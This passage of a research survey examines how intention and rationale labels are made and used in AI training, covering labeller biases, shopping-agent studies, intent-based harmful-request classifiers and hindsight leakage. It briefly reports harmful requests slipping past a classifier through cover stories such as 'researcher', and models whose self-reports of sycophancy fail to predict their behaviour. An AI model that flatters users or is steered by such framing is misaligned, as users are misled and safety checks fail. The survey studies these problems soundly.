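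In a click log, an accident might be a slip of the finger that opens the wrong product. A labeller that has to explain every action, as in the shopping studies, will give a reason for the slip too. The experiments on accidents studied people. Sikes and Sreedharan's models made a related error by naming goals that nobody had, but every action in the plans in that study served some purpose.

### Character read into circumstance

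People also tend to attribute behavior to a person's character or opinions even when the situation is enough to explain it. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writers' real opinions. Some students were told that the writer had no choice of side. On a scale from 10 to 70, where higher meant more favorable to Castro, they still rated the writers of pro-Castro essays at about 44 and the writers of anti-Castro essays at about 23. An assigned essay is weak evidence of its writer's opinion, but these students treated it as stronger evidence.

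Recorded behavior often comes from assigned tasks. The paid demonstrator in AgentNet who looked up "Travelers" on Wikipedia was carrying out a task, so a labeller who wrote "is interested in travel" would be making the same mistake as Jones and Harris's readers. Joseph and colleagues found a subtler case in tweets by parents exhausted by homeschooling. Many of these parents supported lockdowns and were only describing their week, but their tweets were easy to read as opposition. This evidence, too, comes from human labellers.

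### Blame and perceived intent

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new program. In both versions of the story, the chairman knows that the program will affect the environment, but says he doesn't care about that and only wants profit. When the program harmed the environment, 82% said that he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a bias or part of what people ordinarily mean by "intentionally". Either way, a dataset with such labels would record more intent behind bad outcomes than behind good ones.

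There is some evidence of this in language models. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studies Knobe's effect in finetuned models and looks for its source in their internal workings. Blasilli and Angelini's results suggest something similar. They gave their models 130 misleading charts from a collection kept by visualization researchers, first without comment and then with a statement that the chart was misleading. The statement raised the scores for all motives, and in larger models the scores for deliberate deception rose most. This doesn't isolate the effect of blame, because without the statement the models rated motives only if they had noticed a problem. The prompt also used the word "manipulations", which already suggests intent.

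Labellers who know that an action ended badly can also let the outcome influence their explanation of the decision (hindsight leakage).

### The typical reason in place of the actual one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of shoppers who close a window have found nothing they like and 40% have other reasons. A labeller who can't tell the two groups apart will be right most often, 60% of the time, by always writing the common reason. Choosing at random in the true proportions would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but it would describe shoppers as a group better because the dataset would still include the other reasons. A team that selects its labelling model for accuracy on individual actions can therefore end up with a less accurate picture of shoppers overall.

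Joseph and colleagues included the same shortcut in their instructions. Annotators could infer from a tweet supporting masks that the person also favored vaccines, because the two opinions usually go together. This is a sensible guess for most people, but it is wrong for those who wore a mask and distrusted the vaccine.

Language models also make this mistake, as Yan and colleagues' phone model did when it produced overly general labels. The rule about closed windows in the shopping studies produces the typical reason by design. Models may describe themselves in the same way, since *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls their self-descriptions "generic" in its subtitle.

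### A fixed list of labels

A list of permitted answers can force a choice that the evidence doesn't support. Joseph and colleagues told annotators to make "an educated guess" about a person's stance even when they had almost no evidence. "Neutral" was on the list, but the annotators mostly used it for tweets that showed no sign of an opinion, which doesn't mean that the person was undecided.

Language models work under similar rules. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) required models including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose from 28 labels and return only their selection. They couldn't answer "joy, probably" or name an emotion that wasn't listed. Li and colleagues gave their models an "unrecognizable" option, but the models still assigned an emotion to nearly every post. None of these studies compared the same labellers with and without a list, so they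 can't separate the effect of the list from the labellers' habits.

Later users can forget that somebody chose the categories. *Characterizing Social Media Behavior under Limited Observability* (2026) uses a collection with the same ten types of intention as MIKO. Five annotators judged which of the generated candidates applied to each post. The paper calls a candidate with a positive label "the true intention of that tweet", even when the candidate describes an effect on readers.

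### Actors misreport their reasons too

All these comparisons treat the actor's answer as correct, but there are well-known reasons to doubt it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking people in a store to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In other experiments, outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior as an observer would, by naming a cause that seems plausible. In such cases, a first-party label may be no better than a third-party one, and the two may agree only because both rely on the same common beliefs about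 why people act as they do.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues demonstrated what is now called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as its earrings.

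Timing also affects self-reports. El-Tawil and colleagues used two collections of speech. In one, speakers rated their own positivity right after speaking, and their ratings agreed weakly with observers' (0.30). In the other, speakers rated themselves after watching their recordings, and the agreement was much higher (0.78). El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the difference to the delay, though the second group had been acting, which may have made their emotions easier to see. Speakers who watch their own recordings have much of the same evidence as observers, so their later ratings may agree better with observers' ratings without being closer to what the speakers felt at the time.

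In the social media studies, the post authors' own labels can also be wrong. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of these labels had no reasonable basis in the post. They kept them because an odd label may still accurately report what the author felt, and they expected little effect on the results. Bagdon and colleagues warn that authors may misremember events or prefer answers that make them look good. Some of the disagreement between authors and labellers is therefore the authors' error, so an F1 of 0.40 doesn't directly measure how often the models are wrong.

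Self-reports need separate testing when the actor is a language model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' answers to a questionnaire with 151 people's ratings of how the models behaved. The average correlation was 0.09, though it was 0.40 for how wordy the models were. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behavior about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs when the questions were detailed and asked in the same session as the task. When the questions and the task were in separate sessions, reports about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, no longer predicted behavior, but reports about honesty still did.

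### Uses of a first-party label

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) offered a way to reconcile such findings with the usefulness of asking people. They argued that people can report what they are attending to while they do a task, but become unreliable when asked about something they never attended to. A shopper may not know that a product's place on the page influenced her, but she knows that the phone rang, that the washer is a present, or that she plans to order on payday.

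First-party labels are therefore best for goals, plans and circumstances, especially when people give them before acting, as the phone users in Act2Intention usually did. The author's word is close to decisive for sarcasm, because sarcasm depends on what the author meant. An experiment is better than either kind of label for detecting influences that people don't notice. For example, a store can test whether position affects clicks by changing the order of its products and counting the clicks on each.

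Even imperfect reports from actors about their own intentions are a useful check, provided that their errors differ from the labeller's. A modest sample of these reports can show how often the inferred labels disagree with the actors and in which direction. Researchers can then use the sample to statistically correct estimates from a much larger set of inferred labels.

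## When do intention labels improve a model?

An intention label can be wrong about a person and still make a model better at its task. "I want a cheap washer" may not be what the shopper was thinking, but it can direct the model to the prices on the page. A label may also help regardless of its content, because writing any sentence before choosing an action gives a language model more computation. Researchers can test whether the content mattered by comparing the model with one trained on the same labels attached to the wrong actions or people.

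### Predicting a shopper's next action

The most favorable evidence for synthetic reasons comes from Amazon sessions that Lu and colleagues labelled with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fine-tuned six small open models twice, once on pages and actions alone and once with Claude's reasons added. They counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the shopper's action, including the product clicked or the words typed. They also scored the models' predictions of whether a session would end in a purchase or a closed window.

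| Model | Exact next action, without → with reasons | Session outcome (F1), without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.7% → 17.3% | 26.9% → 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.5% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.0% → 16.1% | 5.7% → 27.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2% → 15.8% | 18.0% → 30.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% → 15.8% | 4.7% → 34.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1% → 7.5% | 10.4% → 15.1% |

With reasons, all six models got better at predicting how a session would end, and four got better at predicting the next action. The best of them beat DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that received only instructions and scored 11.9% and 20.0%.

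The two models that lost accuracy appear only in the paper's appendix. The results are also erratic, since training with reasons raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy by 11 points but lowered that of the next size up by almost 3. Lu and colleagues report one figure per setting, so it is hard to know how much the results would change if they retrained the models. Most of the improvement in the strongest model, Qwen2.5-7B, came from training on actions alone, which raised its accuracy from 4.3% before fine-tuning to 16.7%. With reasons included, it scored 17.3%.

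The comparison also changes three things at once, because Lu and colleagues removed the reasons from the training data, from the session history that the model read at test time, and from what it had to write before acting. Any of these changes could explain the gains. The history is a particular worry because they gave Claude a customer's "shopping journey" and asked for a reason for every action in it. If Claude saw the whole session, its reasons for early actions may contain hints about later ones, which the models then had to predict.

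The rule that a closed window means "didn't find any desired product" may also have helped, because a single explanation for exits is easy to learn and to connect to the action that follows. This would improve predictions of exits without teaching the model why people leave.

### Reasons and customer profiles

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on OPeRA, the smaller public collection of Amazon sessions. With reasons, Qwen2.5-7B's exact accuracy rose from 32.0% to 35.1% and its outcome F1 from 71.4% to 75.9%. But the same four figures appear with a different explanation in a second paper that has some of the same authors.

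Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer-R1*, trained models to imitate particular shoppers, using profiles drawn from surveys and interviews. Shoppers had given reasons for only 207 of the 5,856 actions, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. The researchers first removed the profiles, then the reasons as well. The lower pair of figures therefore comes from a model that had neither, and the difference can't be attributed to the reasons alone.

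Comparing the two versions without profiles is fairer. Some of the models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing good answers.

| Training (no profiles) | Exact next action, without → with reasons | Session outcome (F1), without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 4.1% → 10.2% | 38.8% → 35.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.6% → 26.3% | 44.3% → 32.5% |
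| Fine-tuning | 32.0% → 35.4% | 71.4% → 61.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 34.2% → 37.8% | 67.4% → 59.7% |

Including reasons improved exact accuracy but worsened outcome predictions every time. In Lu and colleagues' own data, outcome predictions improved most reliably. The paper concludes that removing reasons is harmful in all four settings, but this is true only for exact accuracy. Reasons may work better when the model also has a profile, but the researchers didn't test a model with profiles and no reasons. The paper also reports two different outcome scores, 66.3% and 75.9%, for what seems to be the same fine-tuned model, so differences of this size call for caution.

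The Customer-R1 experiments include a good test of whether the profiles' content matters. When Wang and colleagues gave their best model other people's profiles, its exact accuracy fell from 39.6% to 28.9%, below the 37.8% it reached with no profiles, so the model was evidently using what the profiles said. The paper doesn't include a similar test with other people's reasons, which would show whether the content of the reasons matters too.

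### A reward for confident reasons

In the most impressive headline result of the shopping studies, Shop-R1 (Zhang and colleagues) raised exact accuracy from 16.8% to 27.7% by adding reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model. Adding reasons didn't cause this gain, because both versions had already learned from Claude's reasons during fine-tuning. The reinforcement stage used none of those reasons and rewarded the model mainly for predicting the right action.

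It also rewarded the model for writing its own reasons with confidence. At each word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the reward was higher when these probabilities were concentrated on a few words. A model can be as confident in a false reason as in a true one, so the reward doesn't distinguish true reasons from false ones. Removing it lowered exact accuracy only from 27.7% to 26.9%, and the model became slightly better at predicting the type of action.

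Most of the improvement came from exits. The test set contains 690 clicks, 677 searches and 512 exits. Based on the accuracy for each type, the reinforced model got about 206 more actions right than the fine-tuned one, and 164 of these were exits. A model one sixth the size reached the same 27.7% accuracy almost entirely by correctly predicting 97% of the exits. An exit is also the only action that doesn't require the model to supply details, such as a button name or search text.

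### Reasons that shoppers typed

Claude wrote most or all of the reasons that produced these gains. In the original OPeRA experiments, Wang and colleagues used only reasons that shoppers had typed into the pop-ups. In 2025, they tested four models without training them, first with profiles and past reasons, then without profiles, then without either.

GPT-4.1 gained the most from the reasons. Its F1 for the type of action (click, text input or exit) was 48.8% with both profiles and reasons, 45.6% without profiles and 34.9% without either, so removing the reasons accounts for about 11 of the 14 points lost. Its exact accuracy fell only from 22.1% to 21.3%. The other three models' F1 for action type changed by less than one point without the reasons, and DeepSeek-R1's exact accuracy rose slightly, from 15.5% to 15.7%.

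GPT-4.1's large change in F1 may depend on a few predictions, because the score gives equal weight to the three types of action and only 40 of the 902 test actions were exits. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted five of those exits and DeepSeek-R1 one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B never predicted that a shopper would leave. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers train such models to complete tasks, which biases them toward predicting a purchase. Much stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

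The experiment is also a weak test of first-party labels because there were so few of them. After filtering, 207 reasons remained across 527 sessions, so at least 320 sessions had none. The experiment didn't measure how much a model would gain if every shopper had explained every action.

### Labels in the wrong order

*Beyond the Click* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026), a study of search logs, includes the kind of control that the shopping studies lack for shoppers' reasons. The researchers added 532,673 labels to AOL web searches, activity on the programming site Stack Overflow, and MovieLens film ratings. The six types of label come from Information Foraging Theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. For example, "PoorScent" means the results don't match what the user needs, and "LeavingPatch" means the user is giving up on a line of search. Claude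 3.5 Sonnet proposed each label, and GPT-4o challenged the proposals and then made the final choice.

Zerhoudi and Granitzer then trained small neural networks on four prediction tasks, such as whether a session would continue. One version received the text and type of each action, and a second also received the labels. A third received the same labels shuffled within each session, so "PoorScent" might be attached to a successful click. If the third version does as well as the second, it doesn't matter which label belongs to which action.

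| Collection | Average change in F1 from adding labels | Average advantage over shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | +7.7% | +0.4% |
| Stack Overflow | +0.5% | −0.4% |
| AOL | +0.8% | −0.1% |

In the control, labels in the wrong order produced nearly all of the MovieLens gain, which would otherwise look like strong evidence for inferring people's states of mind. The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially as each network was trained from a single random starting point. Zerhoudi and Granitzer themselves urge caution about any gain that doesn't exceed the shuffled version's.

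They attribute the shuffled labels' benefit to the side effects of giving a network an extra input, but the shuffled labels may still carry useful information. Shuffling within a session doesn't change the mix of labels, so a session with five "PoorScent" labels still has five, and the network may learn that such sessions go badly. Swapping labels between sessions would show how much of the benefit comes from this mix. The study's largest improvement was on one MovieLens task, where labels raised AUC, a measure of how well the network ranks likely outcomes (0.5 is chance), from 0.48 to 0.74, but the paper doesn't report AUC for shuffled labels on that task.

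### What the MovieLens labels contain

Even if the mix of labels is informative, it may be weak evidence of anyone's state of mind, because some of the labels may only restate users' ratings. In the labelling scheme's MovieLens examples, a rating of four or five stars is "ForagingSuccess" and a low rating is "PoorScent".

In one task, the network uses the first three events of a session to predict whether the session will be a success. A MovieLens session is a success if it contains at least one rating of four stars or more. If one of the first three events is already labeled "ForagingSuccess", the label may reveal the outcome. Labels helped most on this task, raising F1 by 15.9%. Shuffled labels did slightly better than correctly ordered ones (0.785 against 0.773), which makes sense if only the label's presence matters.

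The version without labels had an F1 of 0.667 on this task. Answering "yes" every time gives the same score when half the cases are positive (2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5), so this version had probably learned almost nothing. Zerhoudi and Granitzer explain that the recorded types of action don't distinguish high ratings from low ones. The number of stars does, so giving it to the network as a separate input would show whether the labels add anything beyond the rating.

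Another weakness is that Claude read each complete session before labelling it, and one definition of "LeavingPatch" refers to the session ending. A network predicting whether a session will continue may therefore receive a label that depends on the answer. Shuffling doesn't remove this information. Zerhoudi and Granitzer note that showing what causes users' behavior would require labelling each event using only the events before it. A fair test of prediction also requires this.

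The paper also reports that the labels are 92.4% accurate, meaning that they agreed this often with the labels three doctoral students gave to 500 sessions. The researchers adjusted their prompts on those same sessions until they reached this figure, and used a few of the sessions as examples in the prompts, so the figure probably overstates agreement on new sessions. The students often agreed with one another, but nobody asked the searchers what they had intended, and the emotion studies found that outsiders can share a mistaken reading. Zerhoudi and Granitzer describe the labels as plausible inferences, not measurements.

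### The purpose of a request

The evidence that intention labels help is better for deciding whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. A dangerous request can be presented as fiction or research, and an innocent one can contain alarming words. For *Paved with True Intents*, six students described the intent behind 1,275 difficult prompts and judged whether each was harmful. The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations because some prompts received more than one.

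In one comparison, the researchers fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.1-8B to give only a verdict and another to state the intent first. Stating the intent first raised average F1 on two validation sets from 0.668 to 0.750. Another experiment measured the benefit of describing intent separately from the benefit of having students recheck the verdicts. A model trained with the prompts' original verdicts scored 0.800. Using the students' verdicts instead raised the score to 0.811, and adding their descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822.

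The best result came from reinforcement learning, with a reward calculated as

*R* = format × verdict × length × intent.

The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. Otherwise, another language model compares the stated intent with a student's description and scores the match 1 if it is good, 0.5 if decent and 0.1 if bad. The model trained with this reward reached an average F1 of 0.836 across five benchmarks. A model rewarded only for format and verdict reached 0.818, close to GPT-5.4's 0.815.

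This comparison is more informative than most of the shopping ones because both models had to write an intent before the verdict, so writing one can't explain the difference between them. Rewarding intents for resembling what a person wrote seems to have helped, although the fuller reward also controlled the intents' length.

The other results are less solid. The language model that judged the intents agreed with a human expert on only 74% of a sample. The researchers also trained models to prefer a student's description to a plausible wrong one. They report that two versions of this method raised the score from 0.792 to 0.812 and 0.809, but each figure comes from the best of ten training runs, chosen by its score on validation data. Over all ten runs, the versions averaged 0.795 and 0.786, so the first gained almost nothing and the second got slightly worse.

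A model can also identify the intent correctly and still give the wrong verdict. When a user asked, "Are you allowed to tell me instructions about illegal activities?", two of the trained models described the user's intent in almost the same words, but one called the request harmful and the other safe.

The students' instructions help explain why these labels work comparatively well. Students had to identify what information or output the user wanted, without guessing at motives the text didn't support. A typical description, "Get ways to insult someone", is closer to a summary of the request than to a theory about the person, and a reader can check it against the prompt. Success with such labels is therefore weak support for guessing why a shopper closed a window, because that record contains much less to summarize.

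### Judging the answer instead

OpenAI has shifted the focus of its safety training from what the user intends to whether the answer is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer alternative. The paper reports that this made answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, safer and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Some of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-5 with the earlier model o3, which differ in other ways too, but the researchers also ran controlled experiments.

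The argument for this approach is that intent is often impossible to determine from a request. A pharmacist and someone planning a poisoning can ask the same question about a dangerous dose. A model that must infer the user's purpose will sometimes refuse the pharmacist or help the poisoner. If it instead judges whether its answer could enable harm, it can give both of them general safety information and leave out the dangerous details. Its mistakes should then matter less, because safety doesn't depend on judging the user's intent correctly.

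Judging the answer may deny the pharmacist details she needs. A system that could reliably recognize her purpose would serve her better, but she would probably have to state that purpose, and anyone can make the same claim. *Paved with True Intents* found this weakness in its own fine-tuned model. When a harmful request came with a cover story, the model often repeated words such as "professor" or "researcher" in its description of the intent and left out the harmful part. The paper's other training methods corrected many of these errors, but about 30% of the fine-tuned model's mistakes persisted with every one.

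Intent descriptions are still useful for screening. A classifier can check a prompt before the chatbot responds, and the best one in *Paved with True Intents* took about 25 milliseconds per prompt. The paper didn't test whether its gains carry over to complete assistants or to judgments about answers.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that focuses on output safety, but its own method keeps the boundary between requests to accept and requests to refuse. After a refusal, the user gets an explanation and a constructive alternative, which are more useful than a bare refusal if the system has misjudged the user's purpose.

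## What happens when the labeller already knows the outcome?

A labeller explaining a recorded action can see what the person did and often what happened next. A model trained on these explanations must write its reason before it acts, so it lacks this information. Zerhoudi and Granitzer's labelling model read each search session to the end before it labelled the first click, and the model that explained the Amazon shoppers' clicks may have done the same.

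Most research on this mismatch studies language models that solve problems or answer questions. Developers often have a good answer but no record of the reasoning behind it, so they show a model the question and the answer and ask it to write the steps in between. Let *Q* be the question or situation, *A* the answer or action and *R* the rationale. These rationales come from *P*(*R* | *Q*, *A*), but the model that learns from them has to produce its own from *P*(*R* | *Q*), without seeing the answer.

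A rationale built to justify a known outcome is a post-hoc rationalization. If it also uses information from after the decision, it has hindsight leakage.

### The child behind the van

Suppose a driving dataset contains 100 clips in which a driver slows down near a parked van that hides part of the sidewalk. In 10 of them, a child runs out from behind the van two seconds later. A labeller who has watched every clip to the end writes "slowing for a child" for those 10 and "slowing because the van blocks the view" for the other 90. But all 100 drivers slowed because of the van, since none of them could see a child at that point.

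These labels would pass an ordinary check, because anyone who plays one of the 10 clips will see the child. But a model trained on them has to explain the slowing using only the video up to that moment, when nothing in the clips predicts the child. It can best match the labels by mentioning a child at random one time in ten, and in nine out of ten of those cases no child will appear.

A bigger model or longer training wouldn't help. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for self-distillation, in which one copy of a model sees the solution to a problem and guides another copy that doesn't. The learner does best by averaging the guide's predictions over all the solutions the guide might have seen. The difference between that average and the guide's actual predictions is an error that training the learner can't remove. In the van example,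 this error is 0.47 bits per label (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9).

### Good solvers, bad teachers

A copy of the model that sees the reference solution recovers from mistakes more often. According to the same paper, a small model that had begun a wrong attempt at a problem still reached the correct answer in 37% of cases, compared with 77% for a copy with the reference solution.

A model may learn the wrong thing from a guide that already knows the outcome. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that models tested on questions alone wrote phrases such as "the given solution", apparently because they had copied the habits of a guide that had been given the solution.

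The guide's advice may also be no better than the learner's own judgment. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) started from points where a model had made a mistake and compared letting the model choose how to continue with letting a guide that had the solution choose. The guide's choices raised success from 57% to 63% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but made no reliable difference for models with 4 and 8 billion.

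*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes an experiment in which giving the teacher model extra information made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms. The review's explanation is that the teacher stops hesitating when it knows the answer. It attributes the decline to the kind of information the teacher receives, not to self-distillation itself, and treats partial hints such as error messages as a different case from complete answers.

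### Measuring dependence on the answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of rationales written this way. A strong model, Qwen3-Max, wrote polished answers to questions that people had asked chatbots. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote reasoning to connect each question to its answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues used three measures of anchoring, their term for how much the reasoning depends on the answer.

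Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that reappear in the rationale:

*A*lex = Σ idf(*w*) × min(tf*R*(*w*), tf*A*(*w*)) / Σ idf(*w*) × tf*A*(*w*).

Both sums are over the content words *w* that appear in the answer but not in the question. The terms tf*R* and tf*A* count how often a word occurs in the rationale and in the answer, and idf gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain the model becomes about each next word of the rationale when it can see the answer. It uses entropy, *H*, which is zero when one word is certain and grows as more words become likely:

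*A*traj = average over positions *t* of [*H*(next word | *Q*, *R* up to *t*) − *H*(next word | *Q*, *A*, *R* up to *t*)].

To save computation, Peng and colleagues took this average over five positions in each rationale.

Probabilistic anchoring is how much the finished rationale helps a model predict the answer. If ℓ(*A* | *C*) is the average log-probability of the answer's words given some context *C*, then

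*A*prob = [ℓ(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − ℓ(*A* | *Q*)] / [−ℓ(*A* | *Q*)],

with results outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. A rationale that doesn't help scores 0, and one that makes the answer certain scores 1. Sound reasoning should raise this score too, so a high value isn't a fault in itself.

### Telling the writer to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to give the answer away. Peng and colleagues tried a plain instruction and a stronger one that threatened the model with punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". They also tried a method in which the model can see the answer throughout, but first writes a skeleton of steps such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", describing what each step does without its result. It then expands the skeleton into full reasoning.

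| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it without revealing it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

These scores are on a common scale where 0 is reasoning written without the answer and 50 is the middle of the four methods. Telling the writer to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased the step-by-step dependence, from 47.5 to 52.7 with the stronger instruction. Someone who screened the rationales only for telltale words would have thought they had improved.

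Peng and colleagues compare this to being told not to think of a white bear, because a writer has to keep the answer in mind to avoid mentioning it. They haven't tested this explanation inside the model. The increase is also less certain than the headline suggests. Before rescaling, it was about 10%, and two other measures of the answer's influence on the next word rose by only 3% to 5%. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, the score rose only from 49.6 to 50.4. An earlier version of the study used a different measure at this level, and the increase it showed was no longer robust after recalibration. There is good evidence that the instruction fails to make the writer independent of the answer, but weaker evidence that it increases the answer's influence.

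### The fall on AIME

Peng and colleagues then trained models on such rationales for 100,000 chatbot questions. They tested the models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition.

| Rationales used for training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Explain the answer | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| Explain it without revealing it | 35.0% | 52.5% |
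| The same, with threats | 33.3% | 49.2% |
| Skeleton first, by instruction | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Skeleton first, by a specially trained writer | 44.2% | 59.2% |

The fall from 70.0% to 33.3% does not by itself show that post-hoc rationales made the model worse at mathematics. The training data contained nothing comparable to competition mathematics, and training a model on chatbot questions might make it worse at mathematics however someone wrote the reasoning. The test also didn't include a model trained on reasoning written without the answer. Only the differences among the trained models can show the effect of how the rationales were written.

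The skeletons scored higher on AIME with Qwen3-8B, at 44.2% against 33.3%. Part of this gain may come from the writer, which had received extra training on examples based on Qwen3-Max's reasoning. Changing only the instruction and keeping the same writer raised the score to 40.0%, or two more problems out of 30, and brought no gain for Qwen3-32B. The skeletons did better than the other instructions on all four of the study's main tests of conversation and instruction-following, so the method seems useful even if the AIME result is weak support for it.

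### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that includes the comparison missing from the AIME test. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, they had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for 935 mathematics problems twice, first seeing only the problem, then also seeing the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that led to it. They discarded any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

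On a test called MATH-500, the copy trained without visible answers scored 95.1%, almost the same as the original model's 95.2%, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively. The damage was large, and training on mathematics didn't prevent it. The length of the reasoning didn't explain the damage, because the model trained on answer-free reasoning still scored 95.0% when that reasoning was cut to the length of the other set.

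Reasoning written with the answer in view often stated that answer near the beginning. The model trained on this reasoning learned to do the same, even though it was not shown the answers to the test problems. It gave its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning on 49% of test problems, compared with 37% for the other copy. It also wrote more and failed to finish more often.

Most of the harm came from the instruction. When Lee and colleagues left the answer visible but asked the model to derive it first, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3, and two neutral instructions reduced it to about one point. This is a concern for intention labels, because "explain why she closed the window" is also a request to argue toward a known result. But they found no loss on multiple-choice questions, where the model selects an answer without having to derive it, and predicting a click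 may be closer to multiple choice. The shopping studies didn't compare reasons written before and after seeing the action, so we don't know whether their models had a similar loss.

One way to avoid the problem is to start from the learner's own attempts. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) repairs the learner's reasoning using the evidence supplied with the question, then trains on the result. A click log, however, contains little evidence for such repairs.

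### Reasons that pass the check

All the harmful reasoning in this experiment ended in a correct answer. Checking the answer can't catch the problem because, as *From Observation to Intervention* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains, a rationale that produced the answer and one that a model invented afterwards can leave the same record of question, rationale and answer.

Instead, they test each rationale on a similar problem. They turn it into a short program, substitute the new problem's numbers, and keep the rationale only if the program still tends to give the right answers. In one experiment with mathematics problems, 86% of rationales passed the ordinary check and 52% passed this one. Using the rationales that passed this test as worked examples in a prompt raised accuracy slightly, for instance from 63.7% to 66.0% on one set of harder problems. They didn't use these rationales for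 training.

A similar test would be possible for shoppers. If a woman opened a page because she wanted a washer under $150, the same reason should help predict which products she opens next. An inferred reason that fits only one click would fail the test. Passing wouldn't prove that she actually had that reason.

### Keeping the future out of driving labels

The problem in the van example occurs in real driving data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs physical actions with a written reason. The paper identifies three faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some explanations are vague, advising the driver to "be cautious" without naming a maneuver. Others cite things that had no bearing on the decision, such as sunny weather. The third fault is hindsight leakage, in which labellers who have watched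 the whole clip cite events that hadn't yet happened when the driver acted.

NVIDIA handled this by dividing each example into 2 seconds of history and 6 seconds of future. For sudden maneuvers, the split usually falls about half a second before the car begins to brake or steer. Human labellers first list the things in the 2 seconds of history that might matter, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. They then watch all 8 seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and write a reason that uses only causes they have already listed, plus any route instructions or traffic rules. If they can't find a cause, they can mark it as unobserved, which wasn't an option under the labelling rule for Amazon shoppers. Other people check the labels.

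Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, following a similar procedure. People are meant to write or verify about 10% of the data. The full collection has 700,000 video segments.

This would prevent the worst error in the van example, because the child doesn't appear in the first two seconds. Subtler leakage is still possible. Suppose a van and a cyclist are both visible when the driver slows, and the cyclist swerves three seconds later. A labeller who has seen the swerve may choose the cyclist as the cause. The label would then contain only facts from before the decision, even though the labeller used the swerve to choose among them. The automatic labels also rely on prompting the model to look for causes only in the history, and Peng and colleagues' results are a reason not to trust such instructions much.

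### A 132.8% better explanation

The NVIDIA researchers assessed the labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 examples. The questions covered the driving decision, whether causes were present, and whether those causes explained the decision. Structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones. If the maximum score is 100%, the free-form labels scored at most 43%.

Part of this gain comes from how the comparison was set up. The structured format requires a decision and its causes, which the questions cover, while the free-form labels did not have to include them. GPT-5 was also one of the models used to write labels, and it may favor explanations like its own. Human evaluators agreed with its judgments 92% of the time, which makes gross errors unlikely, but they judged the same labels and had no access to the driver's thoughts.

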